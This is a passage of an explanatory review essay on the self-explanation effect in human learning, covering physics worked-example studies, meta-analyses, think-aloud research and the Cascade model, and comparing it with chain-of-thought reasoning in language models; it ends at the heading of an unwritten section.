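# Self-explanation in human learning and what it implies for reasoning in language models

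## What are self-explanation and chain of thought?

Self-explanation is when learners explain to themselves, aloud or silently, why something in the material they are studying is so. Psychologists and education researchers have studied it since the late 1980s, mostly in students of mathematics and science. Learners who explain material to themselves learn more from it than comparable learners who do not, a finding known as the self-explanation effect. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes before it gives an answer. Models often answer hard questions more accurately when they write one. The two practices look similar, and several researchers have compared them. How similar they are depends on what happens in each and on when researchers measure the benefit.

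### A minus sign in a physics textbook

A worked example is a problem presented with the steps of its solution, for students to study before they try problems of their own. In *Self-Explanations*, the 1989 study that named the self-explanation effect, Chi, Bassok and colleagues had eight students work through one from a college physics textbook. A weight hangs by a string from a knot. Two more strings run upward from the knot, one to the left at 30 degrees from the horizontal and one to the right at 45 degrees, and the task is to find the force in each string. One line of the solution is Fax = −Fa cos 30°, where Fa is the strength of the pull along the left-hand string and Fax is the part of that pull that acts sideways, along the x-axis. *Explanation-based learning of correctness* (VanLehn, Ball and Kowalski, 1990) points out that the textbook doesn't explain the minus sign.

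*A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect* (VanLehn, Jones and Chi, 1992) describes how one of the eight students got stuck on the minus sign. She searched a table of trigonometric identities without success, then looked up the cosine of 30 degrees, which is positive (about 0.866) and so could not explain the sign. She eventually worked out that the minus was there because "the X component is in the negative direction on the x-axis". The string pulls to the left, and left counts as negative. The same reasoning gives the sign of other forces on other axes. It also helps explain the rest of the solution, since the knot can stay still only if the leftward and rightward pulls cancel. An earlier chapter had reviewed this point, so she may have remembered it. VanLehn, Jones and Chi thought she had not, because she had hunted for the rule for several minutes and four other students had trouble with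 the same thing.

She was self-explaining by the definition in *Analyzing Self-Explanations in Mathematics* (Salle, 2020), because she generated information that the material did not provide and drew inferences to make sense of it. Rephrasing the line would not have qualified. When Chi and colleagues sorted the students' remarks, they separated self-explanations from paraphrases, bits of algebra, and comments such as "that makes sense". A self-explanation does not have to be complete or correct.

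Worked examples leave students a lot to explain. VanLehn, Ball and Kowalski counted 28 physics rules that a student needs for the problems in the 1989 study. The chapter's text presents 11 of them, and the other 17 first appear in the examples, usually without comment. One such gap is in the example with three strings and a knot, where the solution starts by treating the knot, not the weight, as the body on which the forces act. None of the eight students could explain this choice, and VanLehn, Jones and Chi doubted that a proper explanation exists. When the students later met similar problems, they went back to the example and copied the choice.

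### Thinking aloud, teaching and being told

Researchers usually find out what students explain to themselves by having them talk while they study, but students can talk without explaining anything. Thinking aloud means saying whatever passes through one's mind during a task, without being asked to explain or justify it. The procedure in the 1989 study was something of a hybrid. Chi and colleagues invited students to explain what they understood after every line of an example, but the students often made no comment.

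Self-explanation does not need speech either. Salle filmed 33 undergraduates at a German university as they learned to multiply complex numbers from worked examples, and coded the same recordings three times: from the words alone, from the words and the students' written notes, and from words, notes and gestures together. Including the notes and gestures gave a more accurate picture of the self-explanations, and mattered most for judging whether an explanation was adequate. Most of the research relies on transcripts of speech, so its counts of self-explanations are probably somewhat inaccurate.

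Self-explanation differs from explaining something to another person, which requires selecting and arranging the material to suit what the listener knows. Someone who explains to herself builds only on her own knowledge and can skip whatever she finds obvious. Self-explanation also differs from being given an explanation. If the textbook had included a sentence about leftward forces, the student would have had the same information without working it out. It takes experiments to find out whether working it out makes a difference.

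### How researchers measure a gain in learning

In the 1989 study, the students who solved more problems had also explained more, but this correlation doesn't establish that explaining helped them solve problems. Being better at solving problems may have led them to explain more, or a third factor may have caused both. Experimenters therefore ask some learners to explain and compare them with a control group that studies the same material without being asked to explain. Ideally, they assign learners to the groups at random.

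They usually report the result as an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores:

d = (average of explainers − average of control group) / standard deviation

If the explainers average 75 points and the control group 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.2 is a small one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average explainer in this example scores higher than about 69 percent of the control group.

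The choice of test problems also matters. Chi and colleagues observed that students can often solve a near copy of an example by fitting the new numbers into the old steps, so success on such problems is weak evidence of understanding. A harder test measures transfer, which is the ability to apply what one has learned to problems that differ from those one studied. Remembering only that the strings problem had a minus sign does not help a student solve a problem about a block sliding down a slope.

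### How a language model writes, and what a chain of thought adds

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A one-paragraph reply takes a hundred or more of these rounds. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little, over an enormous quantity of text, to improve the model's predictions. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed after training, so a user's question changes only the text the model processes.

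The psychologist Tania Lombrozo illustrates chain of thought with a children's problem in her review article *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024). Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each; how many does he have now? A model can answer 11 directly. With a chain of thought, it first writes that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 plus 6 is 11. In the early experiments, researchers prompted models to do this by including a sample problem with its reasoning written out or just by asking the model to think step by step. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the written "6" becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow.

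A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, without being prompted to. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of text that led to good answers more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. To see what the chain contributes, an evaluator can ask the model for a direct answer, or force one by writing the start of the answer and limiting its length. The chain may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer.

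A chain of thought is only text, and the next conversation starts from the same weights. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, makes this point about a whole family of methods, which can improve results on a task without any lasting change in the model's weights. The reasoning changes the weights only if someone trains the model further on what it wrote. An intermediate option is to use software that saves some of the model's output and feeds it back in later. For example, Voyager, a system that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, builds up a library of programs that have worked and reuses them without changing the model's weights.

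### Learning by thinking

Lombrozo treats human self-explanation and a language model's chain of thought as two instances of what she calls learning by thinking, which is learning without new input from outside. This sounds paradoxical, because it is hard to see how anything new could come from what was already in the mind.

Her solution is that a mind can contain something without being able to use it. In one of her examples, a driver might know that today is Wednesday and that a certain parking lot is off limits on Wednesdays, but still fail to realise that they should avoid it today. The two facts already imply this conclusion, but the driver has to draw it before they can use it to decide where to turn. She also compares Roman and Arabic numerals. XLVIII and 48 are the same number, but it is easier to see that 48 is even, and the usual method of addition works only with Arabic numerals.

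This is fairly clear for deduction and less clear for explanation, where nobody starts from a list of premises. Lombrozo suggests that people's habits of explaining serve as premises. For example, there is some evidence that people prefer explanations with fewer causes that are themselves unexplained. The explanation they settle on then reflects that preference, even if they could never have stated it. She grants that such a preference doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, but she expects evolution, experience or (for machines) design to have shaped these habits to fit the world at least in part. She adds that a false explanation can sometimes still be useful, because it reveals a conflict between two beliefs.

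A thinker with limited time and memory does better to work out conclusions when they are needed than to draw them all as soon as it learns the facts. Any set of beliefs has endless consequences, few of which will ever matter, and the thinker can't know in advance which problems it will face.

Lombrozo divides the results into corrective and generative cases. In corrective cases, learners discover a flaw in what they already believed, as when they try to explain how a zipper works and find that they can't. In generative cases, they construct something new to them. The student's rule about signs seems to be an example.

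Her opening example from AI is corrective. A user asked GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, whether 420 is 60% of 700. The reply began with "no", followed by the calculation 0.60 × 700 = 420, an admission of the mistake, and the correct answer. Nobody had told the model that it was wrong. The way models write partly explains this, because the model had to write "no" before the text contained any calculation, but it wrote the retraction after the product was already there.

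A single dialogue can show that this sort of thing happens, but not how often. Lombrozo cautions that the mechanisms surely differ between kinds of minds, and in Cell Press' *Like humans, artificial minds can learn by thinking*, the press release for her article, she speaks of "what looks like learning by thinking in AI". By her definition, getting from a wrong answer to a right one counts as learning. In another sense GPT-4 learned nothing, since its weights did not change and the same question in a new conversation could have drawn the same "no". The physics student at least had a chance of using her rule on the next problem, though students in that study did not always remember the rules they had come up with.

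### A better answer now and lasting learning

Psychologists usually describe this difference as one between learning and performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reserves "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support later retention and transfer, and uses "performance" for what can be observed during practice or immediately afterwards. Either can improve without a matching improvement in the other. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that never found food at the end kept making many errors. Another group found none until day 11 and did equally badly until then, but once the food appeared, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had been getting food all along, which showed that they had already been learning the maze. Performance can also improve without as much lasting learning.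 Practising one thing repeatedly in a single block usually makes people better at it during the session, but spreading the practice out usually leaves them better at it weeks later.

Most experiments on self-explanation test people on new problems after they have finished studying, sometimes only minutes later, whereas most experiments on chain of thought score the answer at the end of the chain. The nearest human equivalent to the chain-of-thought experiments would be to compare people who do a sum on paper with people who do it in their heads, which would not measure learning. To test a model the way students are tested, a researcher would have to pose a related problem in a new conversation that doesn't include the chain of thought. If the model's weights had not changed, it would do no better on that problem than if it had never written the chain.

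## How much does explaining to oneself improve learning?

Most accounts of the self-explanation effect start from the 1989 physics study, but they disagree about how many students took part. Chi and VanLehn explain the discrepancy in *The Content of Physics Self-Explanations* (1990). The researchers recruited ten students through campus advertisements, excluding physical science majors. They discarded the data from one student who solved no problems correctly, then left out the student with the middle score to compare two groups of four. The main results come from those eight students.

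Chi and VanLehn point out that one of these students had taken a semester of college physics, although an early report of the study stated that none had. She was among the more successful students. For their own comparison, Chi and VanLehn replaced her with the student from the middle.

### Good and poor problem solvers

The students spent between 8 and 29 hours on the study, spread over several weeks. They worked through three introductory chapters of the textbook until they could answer questions on each one correctly, then read the chapter on forces and passed a test on its concepts. They next studied three worked examples, about strings, an inclined plane and a pulley, talking as they went. Finally, they solved 19 problems without feedback. Twelve resembled the examples to varying degrees. In one variant of the strings problem, a balloon pulling upward on three ropes replaced the hanging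 block. The other seven came from the end of the chapter and were harder.

Chi and colleagues grouped the students only after scoring the problems, calling the four with the higher scores "good" and the four with the lower scores "poor". The good students averaged 82 percent correct and the poor students 46 percent. On the seven harder problems, the averages were 68 and 30 percent. *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations* (Chi and Bassok, 1988) reports that individual scores ranged from 28 to 100 percent, although everyone had passed the same test on the chapter.

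While studying the examples, the good students averaged 15.9 explanations per example and the poor students 4.3. About a third of the poor students' explanations only put the diagram into words, while almost none of the good students' did. In one line of the pulley example, the tension in the string minus the weight of a block equals the block's mass times its acceleration. A poor student remarked that the acceleration was due to gravity. A good student described the equation as "adding them together and seeing if there is anything left over", where anything left over is the force that accelerates the block.

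When solving problems, the good and poor students spoke about the same amount (141 and 122 lines of transcript per problem) and took about as long, so the good students weren't simply more talkative. But they remarked that they had failed to understand something 9.3 times per example, against 1.1 for the poor students, and they usually followed such a remark with an explanation. Three of the four good students, and none of the poor students, said they didn't follow the puzzling line that treats the knot as the body.

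There is also some evidence that the good students learned physics while they explained. The researchers broke Newton's three laws into 12 components, such as the point that the second law involves all the forces on a body. When asked for the laws before studying the examples, both groups stated an average of 5.5 components. In their explanations, the good students added an average of three new components, while the poor students added a quarter of one. This makes it less likely that the good students explained more only because they had understood the chapter better, though a student may know more about a law than she writes down on a test.

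These results don't show that explaining caused the higher scores. The number of explanations correlated at 0.76 with success on the 12 easier problems, but with only eight students, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.95, which means the true relation could be very weak or nearly perfect. The good students also spent almost twice as long on each example, 13 minutes compared with 7.4. Chi and colleagues thought it implausible that time alone made the difference, since the groups had used it so differently, but they had no group that spent the extra time on something else.

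General ability does not obviously explain the difference. Chi and VanLehn found that the poor solvers had higher college grades, averaging 3.4 against 2.9, and that the two groups did about equally well on a test of mechanical ability. But four people per group is too few to rule out a difference in ability, and these measures don't capture interest or persistence. One of the good students explained very little while studying and did so later, while solving problems. Other researchers soon found the same correlation among students of algebra, programming and electromagnetism. Their results made it unlikely that the original finding was a fluke of a sample of eight, but did not show whether explaining caused the better performance.

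### Asking students to explain

To measure how much self-explanation improves learning, researchers had to prompt some students to explain who might not have done so otherwise. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) gave 24 eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old) a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system from a biology textbook, with each sentence on a separate sheet of paper. Fourteen students had to explain what each sentence meant after reading it. At 22 points the experimenter also asked them what some part of the system was for, and asked for clarification whenever an answer was vague. The other ten students read the passage twice without prompts.

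The passage left much unexplained. For example, it stated that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, but not why that is useful. One student worked out that it keeps the blood on the two sides from getting "mixed up". The tests before and after the reading included some questions that could be answered from a single sentence in the passage and others that required this kind of inference, such as why the pulmonary vein has no valve. Students could look back at the passage during the final test, so it depended less on memory than most tests do.

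The students who explained improved by 32 percentage points, and those who read twice improved by 22. On the two harder sets of questions combined, the explainers gained 22.6 points and the rereaders 12.5. The reported statistics imply a large effect size of roughly 0.9 for the overall gain. The explainers scored slightly higher on a standard achievement test, but their advantage remained after adjusting for that difference.

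The comparison was not quite fair, however. Chi and colleagues had the control group read the passage twice to give both groups about the same study time, but the explainers still took 2 hours and 5 minutes on average and the control group 1 hour and 6 minutes. Some students needed a second session, at least a week later, to finish reading, and spreading out study improves memory by itself. The 22 questions about function may also have directed the explainers to the points that mattered. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure as a whole helped, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from explaining.

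Pirolli and Bielaczyc had seen the same pattern as in the physics study among students learning to program. In 1995, their team reported an experiment with 24 university students who had never programmed. After some introductory lessons, one group received training in the strategies that successful students had used in the earlier studies, while the other did similar activities without the training. The trained students went on to use the strategies more, and their programming improved more. This made the causal claim much stronger, since the researchers had changed how people studied and performance had changed with it. But the researchers taught students both to explain the material and to keep track of their own understanding, so either could have caused the improvement.

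### Sixty-nine comparisons

Experiments of this size give imprecise answers. A meta-analysis can give a more precise one by combining the effect sizes of many studies into a weighted average. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, reports the results of a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues. The meta-analysis covers 69 comparisons, with 5,917 learners in total, between learners who were instructed or prompted to explain and learners who were not. It excludes studies that combined explaining with another technique, such as summarising.

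The average effect was g = 0.55, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65. About nine in ten of the studies assigned learners to groups at random, so prompting people to explain does cause them to learn more on average. The average could have been inflated if studies that found no effect went unpublished. Bisra and colleagues calculated that 274 such studies would be needed to bring it below 0.1, so the effect is very unlikely to be an illusion, though it may be somewhat exaggerated.

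The results varied between studies by much more than chance would produce. These are the averages for some of the conditions that might explain the variation:

| Condition | Effect size (g) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Learners studied a text | 0.79 | 14 |
| Learners solved problems | 0.48 | 20 |
| Learners studied worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |
| Prompts asked what a concept meant | 0.87 | 13 |
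| Prompts asked for an explanation of part of the material | 0.68 | 12 |
| Prompts asked learners to justify their own answer or decision | 0.42 | 20 |
| Prompts asked learners about their own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |
| Explaining took longer than the control activity | 0.72 | 16 |
| Both groups took about the same time | 0.41 | 5 |
| Control group did nothing extra | 0.67 | 41 |
| Control group received explanations | 0.35 | 6 |
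| Control group used another study technique | 0.30 | 7 |

Explaining a text seems to help about twice as much as explaining a worked example, the kind of material in which researchers first noticed the effect. But the difference between types of task was not statistically significant, and six studies from East Asia may account for much of it. Their average effect was 1.91, compared with 0.53 for studies from North America and 0.48 for those from Europe. Almost all of the East Asian studies used texts, and almost all gave the control group neither explanations nor another study technique. They raise the overall average, and probably the average for texts.

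What a prompt asks for appears to matter more than how it is worded. Questions, instructions and general directions at the start all worked, with no reliable difference between them. Multiple-choice prompts had a weak effect of 0.24, but only two studies used them. The effect of prompts about the learner's own planning or performance was not distinguishable from zero, and was reliably smaller than that of prompts about concepts. This is a little surprising, because the good students in the physics study stood out for noticing what they had not understood. Bisra and colleagues suggest that learners can answer prompts about planning or performance without mentioning the tested content. If so, noticing a gap would help only when the learner then fills it, as the good physics students usually did. With only three studies, this is just a plausible guess.

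Explaining usually takes longer, but for 47 of the 69 comparisons, researchers didn't report how much time each group spent. In the five where the groups took about the same time, explaining still had a reliable effect of 0.41. The effect was larger, at 0.72, where the explainers took longer, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Extra time probably accounts for some of the benefit in studies like the one on circulation, but it can't account for all of it.

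The measured benefit of explaining also depends on what the control group does with its time. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson tested this in 2013 with children learning that the two sides of an equation must be equal. Children who explained their work did better than children who solved the same problems without explaining. They had a smaller advantage over children who used the time to solve additional problems, and only on some of the measures. Similarly, the average benefit in the table is less than half as large when the control group used another study technique as when it had no extra activity.

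### Mathematics, classrooms and the following weeks

A 2017 meta-analysis of published experiments on mathematics found smaller effects. On tests taken the day of the lesson, prompts to explain had an effect of 0.28 on procedural knowledge (being able to carry out a method), 0.33 on conceptual knowledge (understanding the principle behind the method), and 0.46 on transfer to unfamiliar problems. These numbers may be lower than 0.55 partly because, where a study had several control groups, this analysis used the most demanding one, whereas Bisra and colleagues averaged them.

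Only nine of the mathematics experiments retested learners, after a week to a month. By then the effect on procedural knowledge had shrunk to 0.13 and the effect on conceptual knowledge was −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. The effect on transfer held up better, at 0.32. Soderstrom and Bjork define learning as a relatively permanent change, and most of the research did not test whether its effects last. The delayed results give some reason to think that explaining makes knowledge more adaptable, but little reason to think that it protects against forgetting.

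The evidence from classrooms is also thin. Only seven of the mathematics experiments took place there. Four used tutoring software, which corrects students individually, and the other three involved college students. The effect was 0.38 on procedural knowledge, just short of statistical significance, and 0.15 on conceptual knowledge. A student doing homework can write "because that's the rule" and move on, whereas in a laboratory an experimenter sits nearby and waits for an answer. But students in a classroom control group may also be less diligent than those in a laboratory, which would make explaining look better.

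Some of the variation in mathematics came from how much help learners received with explaining. In about half of the studies, learners had practised explaining beforehand or were given a structure, such as a partly written explanation with blanks to fill in. Prompts with this help improved conceptual knowledge more than prompts without it, but they had no reliable advantage for procedural knowledge or transfer.

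### When prompts add nothing

Even with an average effect of 0.55, explaining may make no difference or do harm in some studies, partly because learners often explain badly. De Koning and colleagues had some learners explain an animation to themselves and gave others a ready-made explanation. *Learning from Instructional Explanations* (Roelle, Müller and colleagues, 2015) reports that the self-explainers came up with less than half of the information the others received, and learned no more than they did. Explaining to oneself is better than receiving an explanation only if the benefit of working things out outweighs the loss of whatever the learner misses.

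Learners can also produce wrong explanations. In 1995 Robert Siegler asked some five-year-olds to explain their own answers before they knew whether these were right, and asked others to explain the correct answer after trying each problem. The children who explained correct answers improved substantially more. Those who explained their own answers, which were often wrong, did no better than children who explained nothing. This suggests having learners explain things that are known to be true. Explaining why a common mistake is wrong can also help, provided learners know that it is a mistake.

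Another remedy is to correct learners' errors. In their second experiment, Roelle and colleagues had 40 students draw inferences from short, incomplete explanations. Half also received explanations tailored to their errors and a prompt to revise what they had written. These students acquired more conceptual knowledge than the other half. Most experiments on self-explanation don't provide such feedback, so their results may understate how much explaining helps when a teacher can correct errors.

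Even good explanations can take attention away from something else. In experiments on mathematics and tax law, prompts about principles improved learners' grasp of the principles but made them worse at carrying out the procedures. In the tax-law experiment, the prompted learners had done fewer calculations while they studied. Prompts can also be redundant. Many children think the equals sign means "get the total", so they get problems like 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __ wrong. In two sets of experiments, prompting children to explain added nothing once a lesson had taught them what the sign means.

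These problems may be why worked examples and prompts to explain sometimes combine poorly. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* covers 55 studies and puts the average benefit of worked examples at 0.48, but the benefit was smaller in studies that added prompts to explain. According to the education blog Learning and the Brain, the researchers guess that students use mistaken prior knowledge to explain the examples. The studies with and without prompts may also have differed in their students and materials, so the comparison doesn't show that the prompts reduced the benefit. Bisra and colleagues, who looked only at studies that compared learners with and without prompts, found that prompts had a modest but reliable benefit when used with worked examples. Together, the two results suggest that prompting students to explain worked examples does help, but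 that the benefit is easy to lose.

### Which learners benefit

Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, asked whether worked examples help students by leading them to write better explanations, and whether this depends on the student. In their study, 115 university students spent 45 minutes on six statistics problems, each about a fictitious researcher who needs to choose an analysis. Half of the students, chosen at random, also saw worked solutions. Everyone had to justify their answers in writing, and the researchers scored how well each justification connected a statistical concept to the details of the case.

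The students with worked solutions wrote somewhat better explanations, and better explanations were associated with larger gains. The researchers estimated that worked solutions, by improving explanations, added 0.43 points on a 26-point test for a student with average prior knowledge and 0.63 points for a student with little. They found no reliable effect for a well-prepared student. Students with less working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, also benefited more. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, with 74 students and three problems, had found no such effect. Bichler and colleagues trust the new result more because the sample was larger and the measure of explanation quality was better, though they say the sample is still too small for the purpose.

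This experiment can't show how much asking for explanations helps, because every student in it explained. The researchers also didn't control how good the explanations were. They scored the explanations on the same three steps that the final test covered, so a student who understood those steps would have done well on both. Still, the result fits Siegler's. Students who know little are the most likely to explain things wrongly, and a worked example gives them something correct to explain.

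### How large and how general?

The smaller figures are more useful to a student deciding how to spend an hour. When both groups had the same time, the average effect size was 0.41, which means the average explainer scores higher than about 66 percent of the control group. When the control group used another technique, the average effect size was 0.30, which lowers that share to about 62 percent. These gains are worthwhile for a method that needs no equipment, but they are a good deal smaller than the circulation experiment seemed to suggest.

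The effect is fairly consistent across subjects and ages. Bisra and colleagues found average effect sizes of 0.57 in science, 0.44 in mathematics and 0.56 in the social sciences. The averages for primary-school children, high-school students and undergraduates were all between 0.43 and 0.61, though 42 of the 69 comparisons involved undergraduates. It is less clear how well the effect holds outside short experiments. Most of the studies that reported their length lasted less than an hour, and the average was lower in the longer ones, though not significantly. Nobody has yet shown that schoolchildren who regularly explain their lessons to themselves, without prompts from a computer or an experimenter, will know more at the end of the year.

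## Why does explaining help, and is it the explaining or the talking?

In most of these experiments, the learners who explained also talked or wrote more than the others, so the benefit might come simply from putting thoughts into words. Psychologists were studying this possibility before anyone had named the self-explanation effect. They wanted to use recordings of people thinking aloud as evidence of how people solve problems, and that evidence would be unreliable if talking changed the thinking.

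### Does talking change thinking?

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that whether talking changes thinking depends on what people have to say, and they distinguished three levels. At Level 1, people say things that are already in their minds as words or numbers, such as the intermediate results of a sum. At Level 2, they describe something that was not already in words, such as a mental image. At Level 3, they have to do extra thinking to have anything to say, for instance because the experimenter wants a reason for each step. Ericsson and Simon predicted that Level 1 would not change thinking and that Level 2 would at most slow it down. Level 3 would change it, because people would have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

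Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head. Thinking aloud produces fragments such as "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". The last two are 24 × 6 and 24 × 30, but the speaker doesn't say so. To explain the calculation to someone else, the speaker would have to spell out what these fragments mean, put them in order and check that they make sense. Ericsson and Simon think that having to explain pushes people towards more orderly and rigorous methods, which are easier to describe.

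Early experiments mostly fit the predictions. In 1973, Karpf gave 60 people problems where they had to work out which feature, such as colour or size, mattered in a pair of letters. The 40 who thought aloud solved about as many as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50 percent longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while proving theorems in logic with 64 who worked silently. Both groups found the proofs about equally often and tried much the same unsuccessful approaches.

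Giving reasons had a larger effect. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In 1962, Gagné and Smith had people practise with two to five disks and then tested them with six. People who had to state a reason for every practice move solved the six-disk puzzle in far fewer moves and less time. Wilder and Harvey ran a similar experiment in 1971 and added a group that gave the reasons silently. This group did as well as the one that spoke, and both needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons. All three groups took about the same time, so the explainers hadn't practised for longer.

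The silent group is the best evidence here that speech isn't what matters. It also suggests that people don't need a listener, although Ericsson and Simon's account of why explaining changes thought relies partly on the effort of making oneself understood. They also point out that people who must justify a move may try out moves in their heads instead of on the board, which would lower the move count in the puzzle results even if people did just as much trial and error.

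In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 think-aloud studies in a meta-analysis. *How do people interpret information about colorectal cancer screening* puts the total number of participants at 3,500. In *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, Double and Birney (2019) report that the meta-analysis found no effect on performance when people only voiced the thoughts they were already having. People performed better when the instructions demanded more, such as an explanation of those thoughts. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the result agrees with the separate experiments on puzzles. It mostly concerns how well people do a task while they talk, rather than what they learn from it.

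Thinking aloud sometimes helps even without explaining. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud did better on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns, by the equivalent of 11 IQ points. Younger adults didn't benefit, and neither age group benefited on three other tasks. The experimenters suspected that talking helped the older adults ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this. On some other tasks, such as recognising faces, talking can make people worse. Since talking alone doesn't usually help, the benefit of self-explanation probably comes from the thinking that an explanation requires.

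### Filling gaps in the material

The simplest account is that textbooks leave things out and learners who explain work out what is missing. If so, they should end up knowing things the text never stated. VanLehn and colleagues found that the good problem solvers in the 1989 physics study did. In a finer count than before, the researchers listed 62 rules a student needs, and independent judges found only 29 in the chapter. When Chi and VanLehn divided the students' explanations into 173 distinct statements, they found that the students could have deduced at most 31.5 percent from the text. The good solvers also came up with components of Newton's laws that they had not stated after reading the chapter, while the poor solvers came up with hardly any.

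The poor solvers said far less often than the good solvers that they didn't understand something. This counts against the objection that the good solvers found explaining easier because they already knew more physics. If that were so, the poor solvers should have said more often that they didn't understand.

### A program that explains examples

VanLehn and colleagues wrote a computer program, Cascade, to see whether gap filling could produce differences as large as those between the students. Cascade studies worked examples and then solves problems. It starts with the 29 rules from the text and some common-sense physics, such as the fact that a stretched spring pulls. It also has a few rules much too general to be physics, such as the rule that a part has the same properties as the whole.

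When Cascade simulates a student who explains, it derives every line of an example from the rules it has. For the line Fax = −Fa cos 30°, it searches its memory for an equation of the same form and finds this one:

component of a force along an axis = sign × strength of the force × trigonometric function of the angle

Cascade then has to show that each part of the equation has the value given in the line. Fax is the component and Fa is the strength, so those two match immediately. Another rule gives cos 30° from the angle in the diagram. Cascade still has to show that the sign is −1.

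Suppose none of the rules gives the sign. Cascade first checks whether it can derive the line another way. If it can't, it tries again with the overly general rules as well. One of them is that a sign often carries over from one property of a thing to another. Cascade therefore looks for something else about this force that is negative, and finds that the string lies closest to the negative half of the x-axis. It then replaces the particular knot and string with variables to form a new rule: the component of a force along an x-axis has the same sign as the half of the axis nearest to the force. It keeps this rule only if the rule lets it finish deriving the line.

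Sometimes even the overly general rules fail to explain a line, as with the decision to treat the knot as the body. Cascade then accepts the line as it stands and stores a rule for making the corresponding choice in similar problems, which is roughly what the students did.

The minus sign rule illustrates the mechanism, but Cascade did not have to learn it in VanLehn and colleagues' tests because the program started with that rule.

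When Cascade derives an example, it also records which rule produced each quantity. Later problems often allow several rules at a given step, most of which don't lead to a solution. Cascade finds a similar example, checks which rule produced the corresponding quantity there, and tries that rule first. If it only read the example without deriving it, it has no such record and can only look for a line that contains the quantity it needs and copy it, replacing the old objects with the new ones. The poor solvers did something similar. They went back to the examples 6.7 times per problem and read 13 lines each time, whereas the good solvers went back 2.7 times and read 1.6 lines.

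VanLehn and colleagues ran Cascade on the three examples and 23 problems, switching some of these abilities off:

| What Cascade did | Rules learned from examples | Rules learned from problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained the examples, then used its records and copied lines | 8 | 15, all correct | 23 |
| Explained the examples, then only copied lines | 8 | 9, of which 6 correct | 21 |
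| Explained the examples, then used neither | 8 | 10, of which 6 correct | 19 |
| Did not explain the examples | 0 | 3, all correct | 9 |

Cascade learned 20 more rules when it explained the examples than when it didn't, but only 8 of them came from the examples. It learned the other 12 while solving problems, though its problem-solving method was the same in both cases. It needed its records of the examples to learn 9 of those 12, because they kept it on a sensible solution path until it reached a step where a rule really was missing. Without them, it often took a wrong step, got stuck, and created a rule for a situation that should never have arisen.

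The same thing may happen in the students. In a preliminary analysis, Chi, VanLehn and Reiner compared one good and one poor solver on the same problem. The good solver got stuck 7 times and seemed to learn something correct 6 of those times. The poor solver got stuck 30 times and often seemed to form a false belief. If this is typical, a test given straight after the examples would miss much of the benefit of explaining them.

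Cascade shows that gap filling is enough to produce a large difference between students who start with the same knowledge, but not that it caused the difference between the real students. VanLehn and colleagues designed the program around transcripts of those same students, and they say they tested it very little relative to the number of assumptions in it. The version that explains nothing is also more extreme than the real poor solvers, who explained a little.

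### Repairing a mental model

Cascade adds new rules to its knowledge of physics but never discards its original ones. People often begin with false beliefs, and in a 2000 chapter, *Self-explaining expository texts*, Chi argued that explaining also helps to correct these. Her account is about mental models, people's internal pictures of how the parts of a system work together. Many students, for example, think of the circulation as a single loop in which blood flows from the heart to the body and back. A student with this model who reads that one side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs can memorise the sentence and keep the model. Explaining the sentence is harder, because the single loop has no separate trip to the lungs. If the student notices the conflict, she has a reason to change the model to two loops.

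On this account, what people explain depends on what they already believe as well as on what the text leaves out. Two students with different mental models should find different sentences puzzling, and even a complete sentence can need explaining. Learning should also change the whole mental model, so that several related answers improve together.

The best evidence comes from the 1994 experiment on blood circulation. Chi and her colleagues worked out each student's mental model from what the student said. All the prompted students who explained a great deal ended up with the correct model, while many of the other students did not. But this experiment has the same weakness as the original physics study: the researchers did not choose who would explain a great deal. Siegler's experiment with five-year-olds is stronger here because he controlled what the children explained. The children who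 gained most explained answers that often contradicted their own. This fits model repair well, but they may also have benefited from thinking more about correct answers.

### Searching for a pattern

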